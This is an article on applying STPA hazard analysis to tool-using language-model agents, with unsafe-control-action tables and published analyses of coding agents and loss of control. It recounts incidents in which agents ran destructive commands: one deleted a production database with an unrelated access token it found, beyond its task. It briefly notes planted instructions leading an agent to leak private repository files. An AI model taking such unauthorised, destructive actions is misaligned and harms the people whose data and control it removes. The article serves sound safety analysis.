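# Unsafe control actions of tool-using language-model agents

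## How a tool call becomes a control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use, ideally before a system exists, to work out how the commands within it could lead to harm. They usually apply it to aircraft, cars and other machines on which lives depend, where a typical command is "apply the brakes". In recent years researchers have applied it to software that contains large language models, and then to agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the tool calls it proposes and returns the results. A tool call is the model's request, with arguments, that a program do something, such as delete a file, send a message, run code or pay an invoice.

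In STPA, a control action is a command from a controller to the process it controls. A tool call with consequences fits that description, so an analyst can ask the same questions about it that safety engineers ask about a brake command. They ask what happens if the command is given when it should not be, is not given when it should be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or has an effect that ends too soon or lasts too long.

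### The agent loop as a control loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. A surrounding program sends it the user's request, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that may include a call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments. The program executes the call and adds the result (a list of files, a confirmation, an error message) to the text it sends the model in the next round. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a call or when the program stops it.

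*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example of a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments and informs the people affected. Its list_events tool returns the entries in the calendar, update_event changes an entry, and send_email writes to someone. An engineer would draw this agent as a loop, with the agent at the top as the controller and the calendar at the bottom as the controlled process. An arrow running down from the agent to the calendar carries the control action, such as "move the meeting to three o'clock". It passes through the tool, which acts as a motor or valve does in a machine. A second arrow runs back up with the feedback, which is whatever the controller learns about the process, in this case from the return value of the call or a fresh list of events.

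The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard manual of the method, places two further elements inside the controller. The process model is the controller's picture of the state of the process, and the control algorithm is the procedure that selects a command based on that picture. An engineer can identify both in a brake computer, but neither is a separate part of an agent. The text that the language model has received, interpreted in light of its training, serves as the process model, so an agent given yesterday's calendar works from it even if the calendar has since changed.

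Most systems have several such loops arranged in a hierarchy, where higher controllers have authority over lower ones. A person who sets the agent a task is a controller of the agent. So is an enforcer, a program outside the model that permits, refuses or requires tool calls according to stated rules. It can do this because the model only proposes a call, which other software has to execute. Leveson and Thomas insist that an arrow in the drawing represents only a channel for commands and does not guarantee obedience, since a command may fail to arrive and the feedback may be late or false.

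### Harm without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault tree analysis, break a system into components, identify how each could fail, and combine the results, often as probabilities. Leveson and Thomas accept that this worked well for electromechanical equipment. It suits software poorly because a program does what its programmers wrote, even in situations they did not foresee, rather than wearing out at random.

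The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Engineers expected these sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software mistook a false signal for a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had followed its requirements. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes this kind of error in terms of a control loop, in which a computer commands the thrusters to shut off while the craft is in the air because its process model incorrectly represents the craft as being on the ground.

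STPA therefore treats an accident as a failure of control, with broken parts as one possible cause among others. This matters for agents because a model can return a well-formed call, and a tool can execute it correctly, yet the call can still delete files that somebody needed. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, they are proponents of the method, and the only support their handbook cites for this claim is presentations at STPA workshops.

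### The four steps, on an aircraft's brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach the method using an airliner's wheel brakes, which the crew can apply with pedals or leave to an automatic brake controller.

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned regard as unacceptable, such as death or injury, a damaged aircraft, or a leak of sensitive information. From these they derive hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions, for example "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". The distinction between a hazard and a loss depends on what designers can control. The designers of a chemical plant can keep the poison inside but can't control the wind, so the release is the hazard and the deaths downwind are the loss. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which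 states what the system must or must not do to prevent the hazard. Since aircraft must not come too close to objects, they must slow down at a sufficient rate after landing, and they must not slow down late in a takeoff.

The next step is to draw the control structure as a stack of loops. The flight crew is above the automatic controller, which is above the brakes. Downward arrows show commands to arm the system, brake, or switch it off. Upward arrows show wheel speeds, a signal that there is weight on the wheels, and fault messages.

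In the third step, the analysts look for the conditions, called the context, in which each control action would be unsafe. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a stated context because it is given, not given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Inverting each UCA gives a constraint on the controller.

| How the command is unsafe | The automatic brake controller's UCA | The constraint that follows |
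|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it | When armed, it must brake after landing |
| Given | It brakes during a normal takeoff | It must never brake during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts to brake too many seconds after touchdown | It must start within a fixed time of touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | It must keep braking until taxi speed |

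The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a correct one would fail to have its effect. For example, if the runway is wet and the wheels slide instead of turning, the reported wheel speed is too low to indicate a landing. The controller's process model still shows the aircraft in flight, so the controller sends no brake command. In another scenario, the controller sends the command but the actuator does not respond. Thomas has since sorted such scenarios into four classes. Analysts use the scenarios to add requirements and change the design, and then analyze the altered system again.

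Two of the four types need a closer definition before they fit tool calls. "Given" covers commands that should not have been sent and commands with the wrong content, such as braking too little or on only one side. A tool call's content is in its arguments, so a payment of the wrong amount belongs here even if some payment was due. Duration applies only to an action that continues until the controller ends it. If the controller instead sends separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, braking that ends too soon counts as a stop command sent too early. Many tool calls are single requests like these, so an error's type can depend on how a programmer designed the tool.

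Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that no fifth kind of unsafe control action exists. An analyst can still miss dangerous contexts within a category. Leveson and Thomas also forbid leaving out a UCA on the grounds that a safeguard would catch it, because STPA works from the worst case, in which the safeguard fails too. A wrongful deletion therefore belongs in the table even if there is a backup copy.

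### The five parts of an unsafe control action

A complete UCA names its source (the controller), its type, the control action, the context and the hazard to which it leads. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, write this as a formula:

Source + Type + Control Action + Context + Link to Hazards

The five parts of an unsafe control action can appear in any order, but all of them must be present. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives an example in which a car's computer provides the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving, followed by a reference to hazard H-1. The computer is the source, "provides" is the type, shift-to-park is the control action, "while the vehicle is moving" is the context, and the reference to H-1 is the link to the hazard.

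Of these parts the context carries the most weight, for a reason that Leveson and Thomas state simply: engineers would not build in a command that was always unsafe. Drivers need to shift into park. As an invented illustration, take an office agent with the tools delete_file, send_message, run_code and pay_invoice, and compare two sentences:

- The office agent calls delete_file on a draft contract when the owner has asked for its removal and a current backup exists.
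- The office agent calls delete_file on a draft contract when that file is the only copy and the firm still needs it.

The two calls may have identical text, but only the second is an unsafe control action (UCA), linked to a hazard such as "records that the firm needs are unrecoverable". A filter that checks only the text of a call cannot distinguish them.

Withholding the same command can also be unsafe. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), training material by an MIT researcher and two Google employees, gives the example of an on-call engineer who can roll a web service back to its previous version. Rolling back is unsafe when the previous version has a security flaw, but so is leaving the current version in place when it is corrupting data. A general rule to be careful with rollbacks would address the first danger and worsen the second.

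Beginners tend to make two mistakes with the context. Some replace it with the result, as in "provides the brake command resulting in a collision", which does not tell a designer when the command should have been withheld. Others write what the controller assumed to be true. Leveson and Thomas say the UCA should give the actual state of the world, and they leave the controller's mistaken assumptions to the loss scenarios. This rule has a practical advantage with a language model that it lacks with a brake computer. Nobody can yet reliably determine why a model proposed a given call, but an analyst doesn't need to know the reason to state the conditions under which the call would do harm.

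### Which tool calls count

For Leveson and Thomas, control means purposeful decisions by a party with authority over a process, while feedback only informs. By that definition, update_event and send_email are control actions because each changes something outside the model. The tool list_events leaves the calendar unchanged and mainly fetches feedback. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to be labelled as read-only, write-only, read-write or execute, with further labels for how confidential the data is and how far it can be trusted. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, currently has only minimal, optional annotations, so a checking program cannot rely on them. No single label fits a tool that runs code, because the effect of the call depends on the code the model passes to it.

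A read-only call can still contribute to a loss. In the calendar example, a user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent reads the calendar, moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that discloses the appointment. No attacker is involved. Doshi and colleagues also cite a case on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in which planted instructions led an agent to read files from a private repository and then publish their contents in a public one. In both cases the reading caused no harm by itself, but it gave the agent private data that a later call could disclose. A read-only call can also disclose data directly, as when a web search for a client's name and illness sends both to the search provider.

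Leveson and Thomas consider it a minor error to classify a control action as feedback, because the search for loss scenarios will find feedback that is missing, late or wrong. But that search can miss a disclosure. The calendar agent's list of events was complete, on time and correct. Their additional security questions cover whether feedback could reach an adversary, but the calendar agent had no adversary. It is safer to write the leak as a UCA of the call that sends the data (the agent provides send_email with private details when the recipient has no right to them) and to treat a read-only call as a control action whenever its own arguments leave the organisation.

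### How the method reached language models

Hazard analysts first used language models as assistants rather than as systems to analyse. In 2023 Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to help analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found its unaided output inadequate, but repeated exchanges between expert and model could produce better results than experts working alone.

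In January 2024 David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed using STPA to analyse the language-model software itself. His example, in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), was a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which are more than a hundred pages long. He chose STPA because it was made for complex systems of hardware, software and people, in which losses can occur even when every component works properly. That October, *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examined how well STPA transfers to AI in general. STPA's main concepts and steps carried over, with adaptations for opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs.

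Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) moved closer to tools in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which analysed an application that recommends hiking trails and calls an outside service for its data. With a language model's help, they listed 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50, far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas advise. However, the control action they examined for unsafe forms was the data scientists' decision to change the model or its prompts, not the model's own calls. They also repeated a common complaint that STPA takes too much time and expertise for ordinary software development. Thomas and colleagues, who advocate the method, have since responded with a single project in which engineers found seven critical flaws in an approved design in 26 hours of work.

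Safety engineers have long assumed that people will make errors and have built systems that tolerate them. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating agents the same way, alongside efforts to train better models. One of its examples is a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that actually fires a cannon, and even an agent with a flawless model would call it.

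Analyses that treat the agent itself as a controller followed in 2026. Doshi and colleagues published their calendar-agent analysis in January. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), published by the Software Engineering Institute in March, examines a system in which a human operator instructs an agent, the agent sends commands through a tool server, and drones patrol the perimeter of a base. One team used the security variant of STPA to prepare defences, and another used system theory to plan attacks. The defenders did not anticipate 11 of the attackers' 21 ideas, and 10 of the 21 succeeded at least partly.

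In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed a coding agent used inside a company that develops frontier models. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and concede that other analysts could draw its control structure differently. They found that delays in monitoring can make an otherwise valid intervention useless. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) applies the same method, STPA, to a program that uses a language model to perform STPA. The language model is one of the controllers, and one of the hazards is a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

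## From a list of tools to a table of unsafe calls

An analyst can turn an agent's list of tools into a table with one row for each control action and one column for each of the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). Each cell lists the conditions under which that call, or its absence, would lead to a hazard. The main difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the actions and which conditions to consider.

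### Dividing the tools into actions

A tool such as delete_file does one thing, so it takes one row. A tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, lets an agent take thousands of different actions. The agent can list the files in a folder, erase a disk, install a program or send a document to a stranger. If the analyst gives the whole tool one row, the conditions have to be so general that they fit all of these actions ("when the command would do damage"), but there are too many possible commands to give each its own row.

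Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to label a control action by the information it carries and to avoid vague labels such as "Command". That is a reason not to use a single row called "run a shell command", but it doesn't determine how finely to divide that row. A workable rule is to separate two uses of a tool when different conditions make them unsafe. Deleting a file is unsafe if somebody needs it, and sending the file is unsafe if the recipient has no right to it, so the two actions need separate rows even when both go through the same shell. Deleting a letter and deleting a spreadsheet can share a row. Some developers already sort shell commands by their opening words. Carlucci and colleagues infer from public documents that a person usually has to approve any command whose opening words are not on an approved list.

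### The office agent

The invented office agent works for a small firm. Its tool delete_file removes one file, and send_message sends a text, with or without attachments, to one or more people. With run_code the agent starts a script on the firm's server, which runs until it finishes or the agent stops it. With pay_invoice it transfers a sum to an account. The owner wants to prevent four hazards, any of which could cost the firm money, clients or its good standing with the law:

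- H-1: records that the firm needs cannot be recovered.
- H-2: information reaches someone who is not entitled to it.
- H-3: money leaves without a valid debt, or a due debt goes unpaid.
- H-4: code runs that nobody authorised or is watching.

Four tools and four types make sixteen cells.

| Tool | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
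| delete_file | The agent does not delete a former employee's medical file when the firm no longer needs it and outsiders can open it (H-2). | The agent deletes a signed contract while the firm still needs it (H-1). | The agent deletes a file before the copy to the archive has finished (H-1). | Not applicable, because the tool removes one file in a single step. |
| send_message | The agent does not alert the bookkeeper when an invoice due tomorrow still lacks her approval (H-3). | The agent sends a client's tax return to a person who has no right to see it (H-2). | The agent sends a draft contract to the other party before the owner has removed his private notes (H-2). | Not applicable, because a message leaves in a single step. |
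| run_code | The agent does not run the backup script when new records exist only on the server (H-1). | The agent runs a script that arrived by email and that nobody in the firm has authorised (H-4). | The agent starts an authorised script after the colleague who was to watch it has gone home (H-4). | The agent stops a script that is moving client records while some of them are in neither the old place nor the new one (H-1). |
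| pay_invoice | The agent does not pay a valid invoice when its due date has come (H-3). | The agent pays an invoice for goods that the firm never ordered (H-3). | The agent pays a supplier before delivery when the debt arises only on delivery (H-3). | Not applicable, because each call makes one transfer. |

The table has one sentence per cell to make it easier to read, but Leveson and Thomas allow a cell to hold no UCA, one or several. The last cell for run_code could also include a script that the agent leaves running after the colleague watching it has gone home. The cell for a payment that the agent should not have made needs even more entries to cover calls with wrong arguments, such as paying 5,000 on an invoice for 500 or sending the right sum to the wrong account.

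In practice, an action usually seems to have several entries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines a system in which an untrusted agent works inside a software layer that can reset the agent's memory. The paper numbers at least six UCAs for one control action. In the sixth, the agent stores information in local files and so keeps it after a reset.

Each entry in the grid ends with a hazard, which lets the analyst check the list of hazards as well as the entries. Suppose the analyst notices that the office agent might send an insulting message to a client, which none of the four hazards covers. Leveson and Thomas recommend that the analyst consider adding a hazard or rewording an existing one, since an important UCA that leads to no listed hazard suggests that the list is incomplete.

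### Context tables

Filling the grid by thinking of bad situations one after another doesn't show which situations are missing. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) describes a more systematic procedure, the context table, which John Thomas proposed. The analyst draws up a table for each control action. Each column is a variable that matters to the decision, and each row is one combination of the variables' values. For every row, the analyst decides whether giving the command would be hazardous, whether withholding it would be, and so on for the other types of unsafe control action.

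The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* apply this to the command that opens a train's doors. The table uses five variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is aligned with the platform, whether something obstructs the door, and whether the door is already open. If each has two values, the table has 32 rows. In one row, the train is stopped at the platform, there is no emergency, and the door is closed and unobstructed, so opening it is routine. If the train is moving and the other values stay the same, opening the door is dangerous.

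Here is a small context table for the office agent's delete_file, again invented, with two variables and two of the four types:

| The firm needs the file | Outsiders can open the file | Deleting it | Not deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Unsafe (H-1) | No hazard |
| Yes | Yes | Unsafe (H-1) | Unsafe (H-2) |
| No | No | No hazard | No hazard |
| No | Yes | No hazard | Unsafe (H-2) |

If outsiders can open a file that the firm needs, the agent does harm whether it deletes the file or leaves it alone. An analyst who wrote the two UCAs on different days might not notice that they conflict. Petzold and von Hanxleden use such tables to generate a model of a controller's behaviour automatically, and they assume that someone has already removed such contradictions. Rewording the two rules cannot remove this contradiction, because the safe action is to close the folder to outsiders and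 the agent has no tool for that. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to check that a controller has every control action it needs to meet its responsibilities. A row in which every available choice is unsafe is a good place to look for a missing control action.

A variable belongs in the table if changing its value changes the verdict in at least one row. File size would not meet this test, and neither would the existence of a backup, because an STPA analysis does not rely on safeguards. An archive would count if the firm's normal procedure is to keep the record there from then on, because the agent is then deleting a duplicate. The state of the archive copy (not begun, under way, finished) is therefore a reasonable third variable, and the entry about deleting a file too early depends on it. Adding it increases the table from four rows to twelve.

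For a conventional controller, the analyst takes the variables from the process model that its designers wrote down. A language model has no written process model, so the analyst has to derive the variables from the hazards. These variables may include facts that no tool can look up. For example, the file system records when someone last opened a contract, but not whether the firm still needs it.

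### How many checks the table takes

The size of the task follows from two formulas:

slots = 4 × number of actions

checks = slots × product of the numbers of values of the context variables

The office agent has four actions, which gives 16 slots. If each action has three context variables, one with three values and two with two, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and 16 × 12 = 192 checks. At a minute each, the checks take a little over three hours. Leaving out the three slots where duration does not apply reduces the total to 13 × 12 = 156. When the actions have different variables, the analyst calculates the number of checks for each action separately and adds the results.

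*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could yield 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. The estimate assumes one UCA per slot and four scenarios per UCA, and it does not count the combinations of conditions to check when looking for those UCAs. With twelve combinations per slot, as in the office agent example, 80 slots would take 960 checks.

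In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' example, the number of UCAs grows in proportion to the number of actions, so twice as many actions would give 160 UCAs. The exponential growth they warn of comes from context variables. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the checks, so ten of them give every action 1,024 rows.

The written table grows more slowly than the number of checks because many rows can be merged into one UCA. In the delete_file table, deletion is unsafe in both rows where the firm needs the file, regardless of who can open it, so a single UCA covers both. The analyst still has to check each row before merging it with another.

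### A published table for a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a company's internal coding agent includes a complete table. The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team that oversees the system, a software engineer who gives the agent its tasks, and the agent, which changes the company's codebase. The analysis assumes that safeguards are already in place, including automated monitoring, human review of code before merging, and limits on what at least some agents can access.

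Of the six losses they define, Carlucci and colleagues concentrate on two: the loss of proprietary information, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Their eight hazards mostly describe the state of the company's oversight. For instance, the agent may have more permissions than its task requires, its safeguards may not match its abilities, or it may act faster than anyone can detect and intervene. The table covers seven control actions, of which five belong to the people above the agent and two to the agent itself. These are the agent's two rows, shortened:

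| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | It writes no code although the engineer has given a valid instruction. | It writes code with security holes, backdoors or other harmful content. | It writes code before it has the complete specification, or after the engineer has cancelled the task or told it to stop. | (blank) |
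| Execute shell commands | It does not execute commands that the task requires. | It executes commands that exceed the scope of its task. | (blank) | (blank) |

The shell row shows how a coarse division can miss unsafe calls. "Exceeds the scope of the task" covers an agent that reads passwords when its job is to fix a spelling mistake, but not one that has permission to clear out old data and deletes the wrong table. Carlucci and colleagues chose a high level of abstraction because a full model of reviews, access controls and restricted environments would have been too dense for an exploratory paper. They also state that their UCAs are a subset of those a full application would produce.

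The hazard links in this row are harder to defend. Carlucci and colleagues link the failure to execute a necessary command to two hazards: the safeguards do not match the model's abilities, and the agent's task exceeds what the company has validated. It is hard to see how the failure would cause either hazard, though an overly difficult task might explain why an agent fails to act. Leveson and Thomas suggest adding a comment whenever such a link is not obvious. Without one, a reader may suspect that the list is missing a hazard, such as "necessary maintenance is not done".

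### What a blank cell means

Nine of the 28 cells in the table by Carlucci and colleagues contain only a dash, including every cell in the duration column. A dash could mean that that type of unsafe control action cannot apply, that the analysts looked and found nothing, or that they did not look, and a reader can't tell which.

Leveson and Thomas's analysis of an airliner's crew, who can switch off the automatic brake unit, shows how to avoid the ambiguity. They mark the duration cell for the "off" command "not applicable" because off and on are separate commands, and they point to the row for the "on" command, which covers the danger of the unit staying off too long. They also tell analysts to verify every cell they believe does not apply. 向山 (2025), in a Japanese note of practical advice on STPA, recommends listing all combinations of control action, type and situation. An analyst may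 drop a combination that is logically possible but clearly could not happen in reality, provided they record the reason.

For shell commands the reason "it has no duration" would be wrong. A command can start a server that runs for weeks, or a database transfer that takes an hour. The following entries for the two blank cells are invented illustrations and do not come from Carlucci and colleagues:

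- Out of order: the coding agent executes the command that removes the old database tables before the copy to the new ones has finished.
- Too late: it executes a command after the engineer has told it to stop.
- Stopped too soon: it interrupts a database conversion when half of the records are in the new format and the program can read only the old one.
- Kept up too long: it leaves a test server running and open to the internet after the task has ended.

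Carlucci and colleagues include the second of these in the row for writing code, so its absence from the shell row looks like an oversight. Their list of loss scenarios also includes programs that keep running after the agent that started them has been shut down, but only as a reason why a person's stop command might fail. Someone who used the agent's rows to write rules for the agent would not find this scenario.

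### Disagreement between analysts

A common objection to such tables is that their content depends on who fills them in. Carlucci and colleagues accept this for the choice of losses and system boundaries, who counts as a controller, and how scenarios are grouped. They reply that the method is meant to make these judgements auditable, not to eliminate them. They do not report how much analysts differ in practice.

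*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists an ineffective reset of the agent's memory, which lets old information persist, as an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas would classify this as a loss scenario because the command itself was right. The danger is recorded either way, so the disagreement is mainly about how to classify it.

Omissions matter more, and even the *STPA Handbook* contains them. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues checked examples from it, they found that a radiation therapy hazard, the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient, was not linked to the loss that covers physical injury to patients and non-patients.

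Supporters of STPA think its fixed forms make the results depend somewhat less on the analyst. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) sets "less dependence on who is doing the analysis" as a goal for the later search for scenarios and presents the five-part form of a UCA as the model. 向山 argues that analysts who look for dangerous scenarios directly in a control structure diagram tend to be one-sided or leave large gaps, and that filling in a template makes the analysis somewhat more objective and complete.

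The fixed form lets a reviewer dispute a single context or hazard link without repeating the whole analysis. It helps less with a variable that nobody thought of, which is harder to spot in the finished table than a wrong entry. Two analysts could fill all sixteen cells for the office agent, agree on every entry, and both fail to ask who can open the firm's files.

### Drafting the table with a language model

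In response to the complaint that STPA takes too long, several groups have let language models write the drafts. Hong and colleagues began with 20 groups of people whom a hiking application might affect and 145 losses that these groups might suffer, and later merged 1,159 hazards into 50. The analysis of the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. People still had to supervise the merging, and the researchers designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards. The language model wrote candidates quickly and for little money, but people then had many more of them to judge. This was a single worked example in a position paper, with no comparison to analysts working unaided.

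To measure the quality of the drafts, Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a picture of the control structure of an aircraft's brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples, and asked for 50 UCAs. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 to be correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. In the earlier studies the paper cites, about half of the output or less was correct. However, the brake system is a textbook example that GPT-4o may have seen in training. The reviewers also judged only the UCAs the model wrote, so the test could not measure how many it missed.

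*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that addresses omissions. The language model first proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions. An ordinary program then creates a slot for each combination of controller, action and UCA type, and the model has to fill every slot with a UCA or a reason why the type does not apply. This makes it visible if the model skips the duration column.

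The number of UCAs still varied greatly between models. On three hardware systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), the average ranged from 45 per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. When the tool analysed itself, the range was 48 to 248. Repeated runs of the same model differed much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 UCAs each time, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of about 17.

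The range is probably wide because the program counts slots only after the language model has listed the actions. With four types per action, 48 slots correspond to 12 actions and 248 to 62, so the models seem to have divided the same tool into actions of very different sizes. The program ensures that every listed action has four entries, but it can't add an action that the model left out. A longer table isn't necessarily better, since no safety engineers have independently scored these analyses. An entry marked "not applicable" can also be misleading. In the hardware tests, one model broke off its answer in eight slots, and the program recorded these as not applicable, though it kept a log where a person could find the reason.

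Part of this problem is easier to solve for an agent than for an infusion pump because the agent's tool definitions are already machine-readable. A program could take the list of actions from them instead of asking a language model to propose it. That would work for delete_file and pay_invoice, but for run_code someone still has to decide which of the things a script can do need their own rows in the table.

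## Calls the agent should not have made

The "given" type, in which making the call leads to a hazard, can usefully be divided into five forms, because a different comparison reveals each one. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | What the office agent does | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The owner wants the 2014 accounts deleted, and it deletes those of 2024 (H-1). | The owner's request |
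| Wider scope than the task | The owner wants one duplicate contract gone, and it deletes every contract in the folder (H-1). | The task, set against everything the call affects |
| Wrong content | It writes to the right client but states another client's balance (H-2). | The firm's records |
| No authority | It uses run_code to install a program that only the owner may approve (H-4). | The firm's rules on who may order what |
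| Harmful only in combination | It copies the client list to a shared folder and then sends a supplier the link to that folder (H-2). | The calls that came before |

One call can have several of these faults at once, and the best-documented accidents with coding agents mostly do.

### The folder marked "old"

For a fuller example, suppose the firm's programmer has extended delete_file so that one call can remove a folder and everything in it. The owner asks the office agent to free some space on the server, and the agent calls delete_file on a folder marked "old". The invoicing job, a scheduled program that writes the firm's bills, reads hourly rates and hours worked from files in that folder every night, and the last backup is nine days old.

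The UCA is: the office agent provides delete_file on a folder when the invoicing job still reads files in it (H-1, unrecoverable records).

That sentence leaves out the label and the backup, and neither affects whether the call is unsafe. The label may help explain why the agent made the call, and a working backup would limit the loss to nine days of recorded hours.

The analyst changes the facts one at a time to find out which ones make the call unsafe. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

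| Change | Deleting the folder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unsafe (H-1) | The invoicing job reads files in the folder. |
| The folder's label is "rates" | Unsafe (H-1) | The job needs the files under any label. |
| The last backup is from this morning | Unsafe (H-1) | The firm might lose less, but the analysis does not count on the backup. |
| The owner names the folder and orders its deletion | Unsafe (H-1) | The owner may not know about the job, which needs the files anyway. |
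| The programmer has moved the job and its files elsewhere | Unsafe (H-1) | Signed contracts that the firm needs are still in the folder. |
| The firm has moved the contracts to its archive | No listed hazard | Nobody needs anything that is left in the folder. |

The office agent must not call delete_file on a folder while a scheduled job reads from it or while it holds records the firm still needs.

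The owner's order made no difference to the verdict. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a folder of useless files that nobody asked it to touch. The deletion still leads to none of the firm's four hazards, so the analyst adds it to the table only if the owner adds a hazard such as "the agent changes the firm's data without instruction". Acting without authority and causing harm are separate faults, and published measurements of agents don't always count the same one.

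### A command that named no target

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) describes a deletion whose target was named in a separate file, rather than in the call itself as in the folder case. Grigorev maintains the servers for the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. In February 2026 he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

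The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again, until he noticed and stopped it. He then asked the agent to identify the new duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner than deleting them individually, and ran terraform destroy.

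That command removes whatever the state file lists. It took down the network, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The automatic snapshots, which Grigorev had regarded as his backups, disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see, and they restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

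With the earlier state file in place, the same command would presumably have removed only duplicates. The UCA is that the coding agent runs terraform destroy when the state file lists infrastructure that people are using, and the command does not show whether it does. Grigorev saw the agent's announcement, found it logical and let the agent continue. He calls the accident his own fault, and he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

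### Permission without authority

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes an accident from April 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. His agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found login details that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

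The deletion required an access token. In a file unrelated to its task, the agent found a token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. A single call to Railway's volumeDelete function then took nine seconds to remove the production database and, as far as Crane could see, its backups. On the Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His account ends there, but 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes his post from that Sunday, in which he wrote that Railway's chief executive had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out.

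Railway confirms the call but disputes part of the background. Crane wrote that customers could not limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower tokens existed, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Crane also wrote that Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says that Railway holds separate copies off site and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports his claim that copies existed. But Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups, so customers had little reason to expect off-site copies.

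The token gave the agent permission, in the sense that Railway's software would accept its request. It did not give the agent authority, because Crane had issued it for something else. The call also reached beyond the task, which concerned staging, while the volume held the data of paying customers. An analyst could therefore write two entries:

- The coding agent calls volumeDelete when the volume holds production data that customers need.
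- The coding agent uses a token when the token's owner issued it for a different task.

A token that worked only for domains would have prevented this deletion, but it would not stop an agent with a legitimate token for volumes from deleting the wrong one. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, and it now does the same for deletions made through its API. The call is still unsafe, but customers have time to reverse it.

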